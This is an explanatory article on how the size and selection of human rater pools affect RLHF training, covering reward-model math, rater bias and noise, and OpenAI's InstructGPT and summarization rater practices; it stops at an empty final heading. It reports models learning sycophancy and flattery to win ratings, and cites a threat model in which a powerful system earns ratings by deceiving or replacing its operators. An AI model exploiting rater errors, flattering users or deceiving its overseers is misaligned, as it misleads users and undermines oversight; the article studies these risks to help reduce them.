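# Limiting the number of human raters who train an AI: rater diversity against signal quality

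## The question and how human ratings train a model

Companies that build AI chatbots train them partly on human judgment. They ask people, called raters, to read a model's answers and say which is better, and then adjust the model to produce more answers of the preferred kind. Researchers also call raters labelers, annotators or teachers. All the raters whose judgments train one model make up its pool.

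A model that learns from human raters what a good answer looks like can pick up their mistakes along with their good sense. One proposed remedy is to restrict the rating to a few careful people, whose ratings may track more closely what the developer wants to measure (higher signal quality). But the views in a small pool may differ from those of the population the model serves (a loss of representativeness), and some moral views may be missing from the pool entirely (a loss of coverage). Researchers disagree about how large the gain in signal quality is and how much weight the losses deserve.

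### An exchange from 2022

In June 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published *AGI Ruin*, a long list of reasons to expect that people will fail to control AI systems much more capable than themselves. In point 20, he argues that human raters make systematic errors, regular enough for a short description to capture them. A learner that predicts ratings as well as possible has to predict those errors too, so it will expect high ratings for answers that trigger them. Better learning makes this worse because the learner predicts the errors more accurately.

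Yudkowsky adds that a system which perfectly maximised such ratings would kill the people who gave them. That conclusion depends on other parts of his list, including the claim that a powerful system can earn high ratings by deceiving or replacing its operators. The narrower claim about raters does not require those parts and applies to an ordinary chatbot.

The same month, a user of LessWrong, a forum for discussing rationality and AI, opened the *AGI Safety FAQ / all-dumb-questions-allowed thread* for people who felt shy about asking questions about Yudkowsky's list. One commenter took point 20 as a criticism of plans to teach an AI ethics from human answers. The commenter imagined members of the public marking the squares of an image that show people behaving badly, and expected many of them to mark the wrong squares. The commenter saw three obvious remedies: set the AI to allow for more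 random error, give more weight to people who had answered better, and "limit the number of people that will co-train the AI".

Rachel Freedman, a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) who works on learning from human feedback, responded to all three ideas. She wrote that uniformly random errors are not much of a problem, but that errors are a problem when they are biased in a direction the AI doesn't know. The AI also has to assume something about how people's values lead to their choices, and it can infer the wrong values if that assumption is even slightly off. Her only comment on giving better raters more weight was that she was working on it. By 2024 she was lecturing on the choice of teachers, according to CHAI's *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback and Active Teacher Selection (RLHF and ATS)* (2024). She objected to limiting the pool to trusted experts because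 capable systems need a lot of training data, human feedback is already expensive, and experts would cost more. She suggested that it might help to train AI systems to imitate the feedback of a small, trusted set of people.

Her first answer depends on the difference between noise, shared bias, and individual deviation. Noise varies from one judgment to the next, as when a tired rater clicks the wrong button, and it averages out over many judgments. A shared bias is an error that most raters make in the same direction, so adding raters does not remove it. Individual deviation falls between the two. It is one rater's consistent difference from the average rater, and it may come from error or from different values.

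Her objection to a restricted pool, though, is about money. It leaves open whether trusted experts would make fewer of the systematic errors Yudkowsky had in mind, and the case for restricting the pool depends heavily on that. If experts are swayed by a confident tone as readily as everyone else, the developer pays more and the bias remains. The commenter's own example raises another problem. Two careful people can disagree about whether someone in a picture is behaving badly without either being mistaken, so a remedy that treats the minority answer as error will discard a moral view.

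Three of the four positions in the present debate already appear in this exchange: selecting a few good raters, weighting raters by their reliability, and extending a small trusted group with AI. People who favour the fourth, recruiting many and varied raters, start by asking whose values the model ends up with.

### From a rater's choice to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that get high scores from a second model, which is trained to predict human ratings. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described the version that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Details have changed since, but the 2026 survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* still begins its account of RLHF with the same step of collecting ranked pairs of answers and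 training a reward model on them.

Ouyang and colleagues started with GPT-3, which could continue a text but had no particular tendency to follow instructions. Their raters wrote example answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This produced a model that responded to requests, which was the starting point for the comparisons.

One prompt in their paper asks for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for one's career. Suppose the model writes two answers, A and B, and a rater picks B. Answer A lists five short, distinct suggestions. Answer B opens by admiring the user's honesty and is twice as long, and two of its five ideas are the same idea in different words.

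The developer gathers many thousands of such choices and fits a reward model to them. The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the score. What links scores to choices is a formula that statisticians know as the Bradley-Terry model. Write $r(x,A)$ for the score of answer A to prompt $x$. The chance that a rater prefers A to B is then

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,A)-r(x,B))}}$$

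This is the logistic function of the score difference. Equal scores give A a 50% chance, a one-point lead gives it about 73%, and a two-point lead gives it about 88%. Adding ten to every score doesn't change these chances, because they depend only on the difference.

Fitting means adjusting the reward model so that the formula gives a high probability to the choices raters made. For each comparison, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the rater's choice. If the rater chose B, the penalty is 1.31 if the reward model had scored A one point higher, and 0.31 if it had scored B one point higher. One choice changes the scores very little. But if raters keep picking the longer and more flattering answer, length and flattery help predict their choices, and the reward model will give points for both. This is an example of Yudkowsky's point 20 at the scale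 of a single prompt.

The formula has no term for who made the choice. If 70% of judgments favour B, the best fit puts B about 0.85 points ahead, whether every rater wavers between the two answers or seven in ten firmly want B and the other three firmly want A. Pooling means merging different people's judgments into one training signal, either in this way or by averaging or majority vote.

In the last step the model answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the model so that its scores rise. Ouyang and colleagues maximised the score minus a penalty:

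$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{0}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $y$ is the answer, $\pi$ gives the probability of that answer under the model in training, $\pi_0$ gives its probability under the starting model, and $\beta$ sets how much the penalty counts. On average, the penalty grows as the model drifts from the answers it would have given at the start. The researchers added it because a model trained too hard to raise its score learns to produce bad answers that score well. They used about 31,000 prompts and no human labels for this step. The raters' errors affect the model through the score, even on answers that no rater read.

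The flattering answer in the example resembles a pattern in recent data. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examines conversations in which Anthropic's chatbot Claude risked distorting a user's beliefs or taking over the user's value judgments and decisions. Among conversations with user feedback, those with a moderate or severe risk of this kind received a higher rate of thumbs-up than the baseline. A reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers also sometimes preferred the risky ones. The researchers accept that people may simply want to defer to the machine. The result could therefore reflect a shared bias or a preference that the researchers dislike, and we cannot tell which from approval rates alone.

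### The part human ratings play now

OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) described RLHF as the company's main technique for aligning its deployed language models. Training now also includes other methods. For mathematics and other reasoning tasks, developers can often use a program to check the result and reward the model for correct answers. They also use AI feedback, where a model does the judging, and synthetic training data that a model generates from a written specification or "constitution" of desired behaviour.

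Human ratings remain important alongside these. Sharma and colleagues, several of whom work at Anthropic, write that post-training (the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant) has moved well beyond human feedback alone, but that human feedback still plays a central role. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) describes most providers as heavily dependent on RLHF, though it notes that they disclose little about the process. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) write in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* that reliance on RLHF is growing because many realistic language tasks have no reliable automatic checker. They are proposing a new RLHF method, which gives them some reason to stress the need for one.

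None of these works gives a figure for the share of human ratings in a current frontier model's training. It is clearer which tasks need human judgment. A program can check a sum, but it has no answer key for whether advice to a grieving person was kind or whether a joke about religion went too far. People judge such questions either directly, by rating responses, or indirectly, by writing the specification and choosing the examples for an AI judge.

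### What "limiting the raters" can mean

Limiting the number of raters can mean several things. A developer can cut the pool at random, for instance by keeping 50 of 500 raters. The smaller pool will on average have the same mix of habits and opinions as the larger one, but its mix depends more on chance, and a rare view may drop out.

A developer can also select raters by some standard. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI screened candidates for sensitivity to the preferences of different demographic groups and for skill at spotting harmful outputs, then hired people who did well. Selection deliberately changes the mix of raters, but it also changes any traits that correlate with passing the test, such as education or politics, and the developer may not notice.

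Labeling can also be concentrated, meaning that a few people supply most of the labels (a label is one recorded judgment). This can happen without anyone planning it, for example because some raters work longer hours. If five raters in a pool of 100 produce 80% of the labels and the other 95 produce the rest, with labels split equally within each group, the effective number of raters is about eight by a common measure (one divided by the sum of the squared shares).

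In the 2022 exchange, the commenter proposed limiting the number of people, but Freedman's reply was about selecting trusted experts. A study that finds screened raters do better supports screening, but not necessarily a limit on numbers, because a developer with enough money could screen 5,000 people instead of 50.

Four quantities also need separate names: the size of the pool, the number of raters who judge each item, the number of items (an item being a prompt with the answers to compare), and the number of labels per rater. One equation ties them together. Pool size times average labels per rater equals items times raters per item, since both products count all the labels. A budget of 30,000 judgments can therefore buy quite different datasets:

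| Design | Pool size | Raters per item | Items | Labels per rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few raters, single judgments | 30 | 1 | 30,000 | 1,000 |
| Few raters, repeated judgments | 30 | 5 | 6,000 | 1,000 |
| Many raters, single judgments | 3,000 | 1 | 30,000 | 10 |
| Many raters, repeated judgments | 3,000 | 5 | 6,000 | 10 |

At a fixed price per judgment, all four cost the same, apart from the expense of recruiting and training raters. Limiting the number of raters therefore doesn't limit the amount of data until the raters run out of hours. Freedman's point about cost applies to experts because each of their judgments costs more.

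A small pool of raters can produce many comparisons. For InstructGPT, about 40 contractors ranked answers to roughly 33,000 prompts, between four and nine answers at a time. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so at one ranking per prompt they made roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons, or at least 5,000 per contractor on average. But these comparisons are not all independent evidence. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted, meaning that it fitted its training data at the expense of new cases, and they had to keep the pairs from each prompt together. Labels from the same rater are not fully independent either, because they all carry that rater's habits.

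Collecting several judgments on the same item shows where raters disagree. The InstructGPT raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so a second rater would have disagreed with the first on more than a quarter of comparisons. With only one judgment per item, the developer cannot tell which comparisons were contested.

Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether their small pool of raters could be used to predict the choices of people outside it. They split the raters into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the group left out. The models predicted the choices of the unseen raters with 69.6% accuracy, against 72.4% for raters whose judgments they had trained on. This small loss suggests that ratings from a few dozen people are enough to predict the choices of the next person hired in the same way. The test does not show how well the models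 would predict the choices of people whom OpenAI would not have hired. The researchers wrote that their procedure aligned the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their raters and themselves, not to any broader notion of human values.

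## What the size of the pool does to different kinds of error

A bigger pool than InstructGPT's 40 or so contractors would have reduced some of the errors in the ratings and left others as they were. A short formula separates the two. To keep it simple, suppose that raters give scores instead of choosing between two answers, and that the developer wants to know how many points a warm tone should add to an answer. Write $y_{ij}$ for the $j$-th label from rater $i$. It has four parts:

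$$y_{ij} = v + b + a_i + e_{ij}$$

Here $v$ is the target value, the number of points a warm tone should earn under the developer's intended standard. The other three terms are the errors from the 2022 exchange: $b$ is the shared bias, here in favour of warmth, $a_i$ is rater $i$'s individual deviation, and $e_{ij}$ is the noise. The deviations average to zero over everyone the developer might have hired, and the noise averages to zero over many labels.

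Now the developer draws $n$ raters at random, collects $m$ labels from each and takes the average. Subtracting $v$ leaves $b$, plus the average of the $n$ deviations, plus the average of the $nm$ noise terms. Averaging independent quantities divides their variance by their number. If the deviations have variance $\sigma_a^2$ and the noise has variance $\sigma_e^2$, the expected squared error is

$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma_a^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{nm}$$

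Buying more labels from the same people raises $m$, which shrinks only the noise term. If a pool of 40 includes several people who strongly dislike a warm tone, their dislike shows up in every batch of labels, and the reward model learns it as if it were a general preference. Hiring more people raises $n$, which shrinks the individual-deviation term as well as the noise term. Neither approach changes $b^2$.

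When some raters produce far more labels than others, the effective number of raters replaces $n$ in the individual-deviation term. The earlier pool of 100 raters has an effective number of only about eight, so when $\sigma_a = 1$ the term is 0.13 instead of 0.01.

### A worked example

In an illustrative example, the budget is 10,000 labels, $\sigma_a = \sigma_e = 1$, and the shared bias is 0.5. These numbers do not come from any study.

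| Pool | Squared shared error | Individual deviation | Noise | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people drawn at random | 0.2500 | 0.0010 | 0.0001 | 0.2511 |
| 40 people drawn at random | 0.2500 | 0.0250 | 0.0001 | 0.2751 |
| 40 selected people with a bias of 0.3 | 0.0900 | 0.0250 | 0.0001 | 0.1151 |
| The same 40, whose values also differ from the population's by 0.3 | 0.3600 | 0.0250 | 0.0001 | 0.3851 |

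Cutting the pool from 1,000 to 40 at random raises the error by about a tenth and brings no benefit. If the developer can find 40 people whose shared bias is 0.3 instead of 0.5, the error falls by more than half. A selected pool of 40 has the same error as the pool of 1,000 when its shared bias is about 0.475, a reduction of only 5%.

The break-even point is so low because the example starts with a large shared bias. With a bias of 0.1, the pool of 1,000 would have an error of 0.0111. Forty selected people would have an error of 0.0251 even with no shared bias, so selecting them could not reduce the error. The case for a small pool is strongest where people generally make the same large mistake and some of them can learn to avoid it. Whether such people exist has to be tested for each mistake.

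Selected people may hold different values from the population the model serves. In the last row, they like warmth 0.3 points more than the population does, which raises their total bias to 0.6 and makes their error larger than that of 40 people off the street. If they liked warmth 0.3 points less, the difference would happen to cancel their existing bias, and the error would be only 0.0251.

The developer cannot distinguish these cases using the labels alone. A group with a bias of 0.3 and a value difference of 0.3 produces the same labels as a group with a bias of 0.6 and ordinary values. Comparing raters with one another gives estimates of $\sigma_a$ and $\sigma_e$, but anything all the raters share cancels out, so they can agree closely and still share a large bias.

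### Small pools and clustered pools

When the pool is small, one rater's deviations can change the result, as *Two Emojis of Difference* (Sadab and Sakhawat, 2026) shows in an audit of its own benchmark. Three fluent Bangla speakers scored the emojis that eight language models had chosen to convey the emotion in each of 290 sentences, which gave 6,960 scores. Dropping one rater changed the winning model in two cases out of three. Claude 3 Haiku came first with one pair of raters and last with another.

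Models that used more emojis got higher scores, and much of this apparently general preference came from one of the three raters. That rater added about 0.33 points on a five-point scale for each extra emoji, another added 0.09, and the third showed no clear effect.

Sadab and Sakhawat then calculated how many raters a reliable ranking would need. Their formula, like the one above, has a term that only adding raters can reduce. With 290 sentences, they would need 27 raters to reach a reliability of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. With three raters, no number of sentences would be enough. The figure of 27 depends on how much three people differed over emojis, so it doesn't indicate the right pool size for a chatbot. But in any task where raters differ consistently, adding items can improve reliability only up to a limit.

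Random drawing is also an idealisation. AI companies often hire raters through a few outside firms, and people on one team share managers, instructions and working hours. An error common to one team averages out over many teams but not over the people within it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, apply a standard formula from survey statistics to this problem. If $N$ raters work in teams of $s$, and the errors of two people on the same team have correlation $\rho$, the pool is worth

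$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(s-1)\rho}$$

independent raters. With 1,000 raters in five teams of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, that comes to about 48. Doubling every team to 400 people raises it only to 49. Splitting the original 1,000 into ten teams of 100 raises it to 92. On these assumptions, a developer who wants a bigger pool should look for new teams before adding people to the old ones.

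Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose the correlation of 0.1 for illustration and note that researchers have not directly measured it among RLHF raters. Their main concern is an error that could affect all the teams at once. They suggest that exhausting or distressing work makes raters favour answers that offer immediate, unconditional comfort. If 20% of judgments come from raters in that state, and the state raises the chance of choosing the comforting answer by 15 percentage points, the pooled preference shifts by three points, whatever the size of the pool. This is still a hypothesis, because the evidence that rating work causes such strain comes mainly from content moderation, with little direct evidence about people who compare chatbot answers.

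### Why training magnifies a shared bias

Squared error understates the harm that a shared bias can do, because it measures only how accurately the ratings estimate each answer's quality. Training pushes the model towards the highest-scoring answers, and a shared bias can change which answers those are.

Suppose an honest answer is worth 1.0 and a flattering answer to the same prompt is worth 0.8, but every rater overrates the flattering one by 0.4. The flattering answer then scores 1.2 and wins. Adding raters only makes the developer more confident in that wrong score, while a small, noisy pool would sometimes rank the answers correctly. If a single rater's comparison of the two answers varies with a standard deviation of 1, one rater puts the honest answer ahead 42% of the time. The average of 100 raters does so about 2% of the time, and the average of 10,000 almost never does.

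The reinforcement learning step then widens the gap. At the ideal end point of this training, a score advantage of $\Delta r$ multiplies the odds of one answer over another by $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is again the weight of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Suppose the starting model gives the honest and the flattering answer equally often. With $\beta = 1$, training on the biased scores raises the flattering answer's share of the two to 55%, while training on the true values would lower it to 45%. With $\beta = 0.1$, the shares are 88% and 12%. The same bias of 0.4 therefore changes behaviour much more when the penalty is weaker.

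In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove a more general result about sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user's false belief. Under light training, sycophancy increases if agreeing answers have a higher average score than correcting answers, when each answer is weighted by how likely the starting model is to give it. The proof assumes that the developer knows the exact probability with which the whole population prefers one answer to another, as if labels were unlimited, so this increase can't come from a shortage of raters.

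That condition can fail even when most raters prefer agreement, because it also depends on how strong the preferences are. A few comparisons that the agreeing answer loses overwhelmingly can outweigh many that it wins narrowly.

Shapira and colleagues also tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers for each prompt and compared the average scores. The agreeing answers scored higher on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. They then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers made the result more sycophantic on the prompts where agreement scored higher, and more truthful on the rest.

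So the same pressure pushes the model toward the correct answer on most of these prompts and toward a wrong one on a large minority. Some of the wrong scores may not come from the raters, since a reward model can also fail to identify the correct answer.

When the developer knows the direction of a bias, they can correct for it without changing the pool. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that keeps training from increasing sycophancy, and the developer can subtract it from the score. Applying the penalty requires reliably detecting when a response agrees with a user's false belief, which is hard because users often only imply what they believe.

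### Majorities and the jury theorem

Majority voting has a similar weakness. Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, assumes that a question has a right answer and that each voter independently picks it with probability $p$. If $p$ is above one half, the majority's chance of being right rises toward certainty as the group grows. With $p = 0.6$, one voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of 11 about 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time.

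If $p$ is below one half, larger groups do worse, and the best jury is a single person. For raters who compare the honest answer with the flattering one, $p = 0.42$.

The theorem also requires the voters' errors to be independent, but a feature that misleads one rater will often mislead others. Suppose each rater is right 70% of the time on four fifths of the comparisons. On the remaining fifth, the worse answer is flattering, and each rater is right only 20% of the time. Each rater's average accuracy is still 60%. A majority of 11 is now right about 74% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 80%. Adding more raters doesn't raise this further, because the majority in a large pool gets every flattering comparison wrong.

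A large group can do worse than one person. Suppose each rater is right 95% of the time on 45% of the comparisons and 45% of the time on the rest. Overall, one rater is right 67.5% of the time, a majority vote of three raters 68.1%, and a majority vote of a very large group only 45%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes research aimed at proving similar results, in which the best group is small or even a huge group remains fallible.

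A jury corresponds to the raters who judge one item, not to the whole pool. But fitting a reward model to single judgments on thousands of similar items is something like taking a vote among the raters who made them, and the model learns the majority's mistakes about that kind of item.

Dietrich and Spiekermann argue in *Jury Theorems* (2016) that accuracy and independence are in fundamental tension. A detailed rulebook for raters, for example, can make each person more accurate, but everyone who follows it will also repeat its mistakes.

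### Random errors in the labels

The formula suggests that noise is almost harmless, and experiments on reward models partly support this. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) reports tests in which the preferred and rejected answers were swapped in a random 30% of human comparisons. Reward models trained on the altered data still reached between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. The tests covered four public datasets and models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters.

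The arithmetic explains why. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of labels flip at random, a preference of probability $p$ becomes

$$p(1-\varepsilon) + (1-p)\varepsilon = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1-2\varepsilon)\left(p-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

The preference moves towards 50% but does not cross it unless more than half the labels flip. With 30% flipped, an 80% preference for answer B becomes a 62% preference for B. Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, so it changes little, but the gap between the two scores falls from 1.39 to 0.49. As Shen and colleagues flipped more labels, the reward models' predictions also gathered around 50%.

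More recent work shows that the smaller gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers matters. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) flipped labels in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public set of about 160,000 comparisons. Flipping 10% of them reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. But the average score gap halved with about 16% of labels wrong for a model with 86 million parameters, and with about 33% wrong for one with 2 billion.

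The correlation between an answer's score and its length also rose, from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of the labels flipped. Random errors can therefore strengthen a systematic error. When the labels carry less information about quality, a surface feature such as length accounts for more of the score.

Wu then used the damaged reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. The improvement shrank as Wu flipped more labels and disappeared when half were flipped, even though the damaged model's own scores kept rising. The reward model with no added flips judged the results, so the test would have missed any fault that the original raters shared.

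If the flip rate is known and is the same everywhere, the developer can correct for it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a correction for direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Let $L$ be the training penalty for the label as recorded and $L'$ the penalty for the opposite label. The corrected penalty is

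$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)L - \varepsilon L'}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

On average, the corrected penalty equals the one that clean labels would have produced. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$ the denominator is zero, because the labels contain no information. Below that, the correction requires more labels. At a flip rate of 30%, the signal shrinks to 0.4 of its size, so the developer needs roughly six times as many labels for the same precision. Removing careless raters can therefore save money even if their errors are random, but buying more labels would also solve the problem.

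### Errors that depend on the item

Real errors tend to cluster, and neither more labels nor a uniform correction removes clustered errors. Suppose 10% of all labels are wrong. If the errors are random, the right answer still gets most of the labels wherever raters clearly prefer it. If the errors all fall on prompts where the user states a false belief, and those prompts make up 10% of the data, the labels on them give a near-perfect signal for training the reward model to favor agreeing with the user.

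Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) formalize this in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*. If item $x$ has probability $\rho(x)$ of a wrong label, its expected training penalty is $1-\rho(x)$ times the penalty against the true label plus $\rho(x)$ times the penalty against the wrong one. When $\rho(x)$ is high, the reward model lowers its penalty mostly by fitting the wrong label.

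In Wu's experiments, flipping 30% of labels left the signal largely intact when the flips fell on the pairs with the widest score gaps, but nearly eliminated it when they fell on the pairs with the narrowest gaps. This is a problem for real data because raters agree less when two answers are close in quality, as Shen and colleagues note. In *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025), where the chance of a flip depends on the item, DPO's accuracy also drops quickly as the flip rate rises, while methods designed for noisy labels hold up better.

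In an earlier experiment, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, 2024) trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF and ranked its pairs by how strongly the models, on average, supported the human label. Reward models trained on pairs from the lowest 20% did worse than guessing. Flipping those labels improved the results, whereas flipping low-ranked pairs in Wu's experiment ruined them. The results probably differ because Wu's pairs were near-ties, while the models clearly favored the opposite label on Wang and colleagues' lowest-ranked pairs.

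It is harder to tell whether a label that the models contradict is wrong. Pan and colleagues used a program that flags suspect labels and obtained error rates ranging from 1.4% in one public dataset to 48% in a preference dataset called SHP, with 39% in HH-RLHF. If all the labels flagged in SHP were random errors, a model could learn almost nothing from it. Some may be mistakes, but a program that looks for labels inconsistent with the rest will also flag the honest judgments of people whose values differ from the majority's.

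## The case for a few selected raters

The case for a small pool rests largely on direct contact between the developer and the raters. A few dozen people cannot stand in for the public, but a developer can test them before hiring, teach them the task, discuss hard cases with them and dismiss those whose work stays poor. When a label contradicts the rest, a developer with 40 raters can ask the person who gave it for a reason, which is mostly impossible with 4,000. The developer then knows what standard the raters are applying and can state it openly.

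Checking raters also gets harder as the pool grows. Suppose raters typically agree with the researchers on 73% of comparisons, and the researchers want to estimate each rater's own rate. If they judge 100 of a rater's comparisons, the estimate has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. For 40 raters, that takes 4,000 extra judgments. If 3,000 raters give ten labels each, the researchers could repeat all 30,000 judgments and still have a standard error of 14 points per rater, which is too large to tell most good raters from poor ones.

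### How OpenAI chose the InstructGPT raters

For InstructGPT, OpenAI found candidate raters through Upwork, a freelancing platform, and Scale AI, a company that supplies labeling work. Ouyang and colleagues gave them a four-part test. Candidates flagged sensitive texts, meaning any likely to stir strong negative feelings, and ranked several answers to the same prompt. The researchers measured how closely these flags and rankings agreed with their own. Candidates also wrote answers to sensitive prompts, and the researchers graded their answers from 1 to 7. Finally, candidates listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognize sensitive speech. OpenAI could not legally hire by demographic group, so the researchers used these lists to build a team that covered many areas.

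The pass marks were roughly 75% agreement on flags and rankings and a score of 6 for writing, though the final choice was a matter of judgment. Most of the test measures how closely a candidate's judgment matches the researchers'. If the researchers overrate confident answers, a candidate who does the same will score higher on the ranking task. Passing is therefore weak evidence that a candidate avoids the errors most people share.

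Ouyang and colleagues kept the team small to allow "high-bandwidth communication" with people who did the work full-time. Raters had a training period, detailed written instructions and a shared chat room where the researchers answered questions. Raters put helpfulness to the user first while producing training data, but the researchers told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first for the final evaluations. With 40 full-time people, a developer can make a change like that quickly and check that everyone has understood it.

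A mistake in the researchers' instructions reaches every rater just as quickly. Ouyang and colleagues told raters to reward answers that admit uncertainty. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could predict the result accurately and listed the factors involved. The researchers suspected that their instruction had partly caused this kind of hedging. Hiring more people to follow the same instruction would not reduce a shared bias like this.

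### Whose preferences the model learned

Ouyang and colleagues describe in detail the people whose preferences shaped InstructGPT. The raters were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. The researchers wrote the raters' instructions and decided edge cases. OpenAI's customers supplied most of the prompts. For most of the project, OpenAI picked its customers from a waitlist that had started with its own employees, which biased the group toward the company's networks. The researchers do not claim that any of these people are the right source of preferences.

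Nineteen raters answered a voluntary survey about themselves. About three quarters were under 35, none was 65 or older, and nearly nine in ten had a university degree. Filipinos and Bangladeshis were the largest national groups, at 22% each, ahead of Americans at 17%. Fewer than half the team replied, so the figures are rough, but critics can use them to identify people whose views may be missing, such as pensioners. Publishing them is part of stating a team's standard openly.

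The researchers also hired a second group of raters through the same vendors, without the screening test, and used none of its labels for training. This group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original raters did, which is good evidence that the model had not merely learned to please the 40 people whose labels trained it.

This result is much weaker evidence that the model suited the public. The new raters came from the same labor market and did the same kind of paid work. The comparison was also easy, because GPT-3 often failed to do what the user asked, and the original team preferred the largest InstructGPT model to it 85% of the time. People who disagree deeply about religion can still agree that an answer should address the question. Only about 1% of the 33,000 prompts used to train the reward model asked for a moral judgment, so the team could have held quite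 unusual moral views without changing the overall result much.

The test in which reward models predicted left-out raters' choices is even narrower, because those raters appear to have belonged to the hired team and passed the same screening.

The screened raters agreed with one another less often than the unscreened raters did, 72.6% of the time (±1.5 points) compared with 77.3% (±1.3 points). The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. People chosen for their sensitivity to different groups may notice conflicts that others miss, or the unscreened group may have had easier comparisons. Agreement is only a proxy for signal quality, but these figures don't support the claim that screening produces more consistent labels.

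### Training raters on the job

OpenAI had worked even more closely with raters two years earlier. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarize Reddit posts. Raters in an earlier summarization project had liked summaries that copied heavily from the source, and the model learned to write summaries that the raters scored highly but the researchers considered fairly poor. Stiennon and colleagues therefore tried to change how raters judged.

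The researchers began by doing many comparisons themselves and discussing disagreements with a few early raters. New raters then took a paid course. On some practice items, they immediately learned which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers did not keep raters who were too slow or disagreed with them too often. In the main task, raters first read each summary without the original post and wrote down what they thought it meant, which exposed ambiguities that the post would have cleared up.

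The researchers continued to supervise the raters after that. They drew between 10% and 20% of each rater's items from a common set, so that they could compare raters and show them where they differed. They held office hours and occasional video calls, and dismissed the weakest performers. They also included one standard type of comparison in most batches to check whether the raters' preferences drifted over time, and found little change.

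On a subset of comparisons, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time (standard error 2 points), and researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time (standard error 4 points). The difference between these rates is not clear, but they are similar enough to suggest that people can learn another group's standard for a task like this. When the researchers discussed comparisons, their agreement with one another rose to about 95%. Discussion may have exposed mistakes, or some people may have deferred to colleagues.

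Selecting raters after the fact worked less well. When Stiennon and colleagues tested this directly on a supervised team, leaving out raters with poorer agreement did not help the reward model, and most other attempts to filter the data made it less accurate. The worst raters had already gone by then, which left less to gain. The labels used to validate the reward model also came from raters, so a habit the whole team shared would not have counted as an error. Even so, if close supervision improved the data, the improvement probably came from teaching and early dismissals.

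### The search for good judges

Both OpenAI projects treated a good rater as someone who agrees with the researchers. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, were interested in people who could find the right answer even when the researchers didn't know it. They were considering a training method called debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a human judge picks the system that gave the most true and useful information. They suspected that judges above some threshold of quality would see through misleading arguments and reach better answers than they could alone, while judges below it would reward arguments that exploit their prejudices. If so, a developer whose judges fall below the threshold gains nothing by hiring more of them.

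Irving and Askell hoped to find or train "superjudges" by following the example of the psychologist Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project. Some of the project's amateur forecasters predicted world events better than their peers and many professionals, and kept this up for years. Practice improved their skill, and teams of them did better still. A short training in probability also improved the results of forecasters in general, even one or two years later.

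The analogy is weakest on moral questions, because no later event settles whether advice was kind in the way that events settle whether a forecast was right. Irving and Askell saw this difficulty and suggested starting with questions whose answers the experimenters know but the judges do not, which could show whether skill in one field carries over to others. They warned that expertise often does not carry over, and that any filter for good judges could introduce its own bias. Using such a filter to choose judges of moral questions would still mean assuming that skill at factual questions extends to values, which the experiments could not check.

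Their informal trials illustrate the value of letting raters ask questions. In one debate about theoretical computer science, the lay judge believed the lying expert because of a misunderstanding about the question, which the honest expert never noticed. In the next debate, the judge could interrupt with questions, and everyone who judged it identified the honest expert. Two debates are weak evidence, but a chat room might have prevented the first failure.

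Irving and Askell, however, thought that aligning a very capable system might take thousands or tens of thousands of people and millions of short judgments. The better judges would get more weight or a supervisory role.

### Anthropic's crowd

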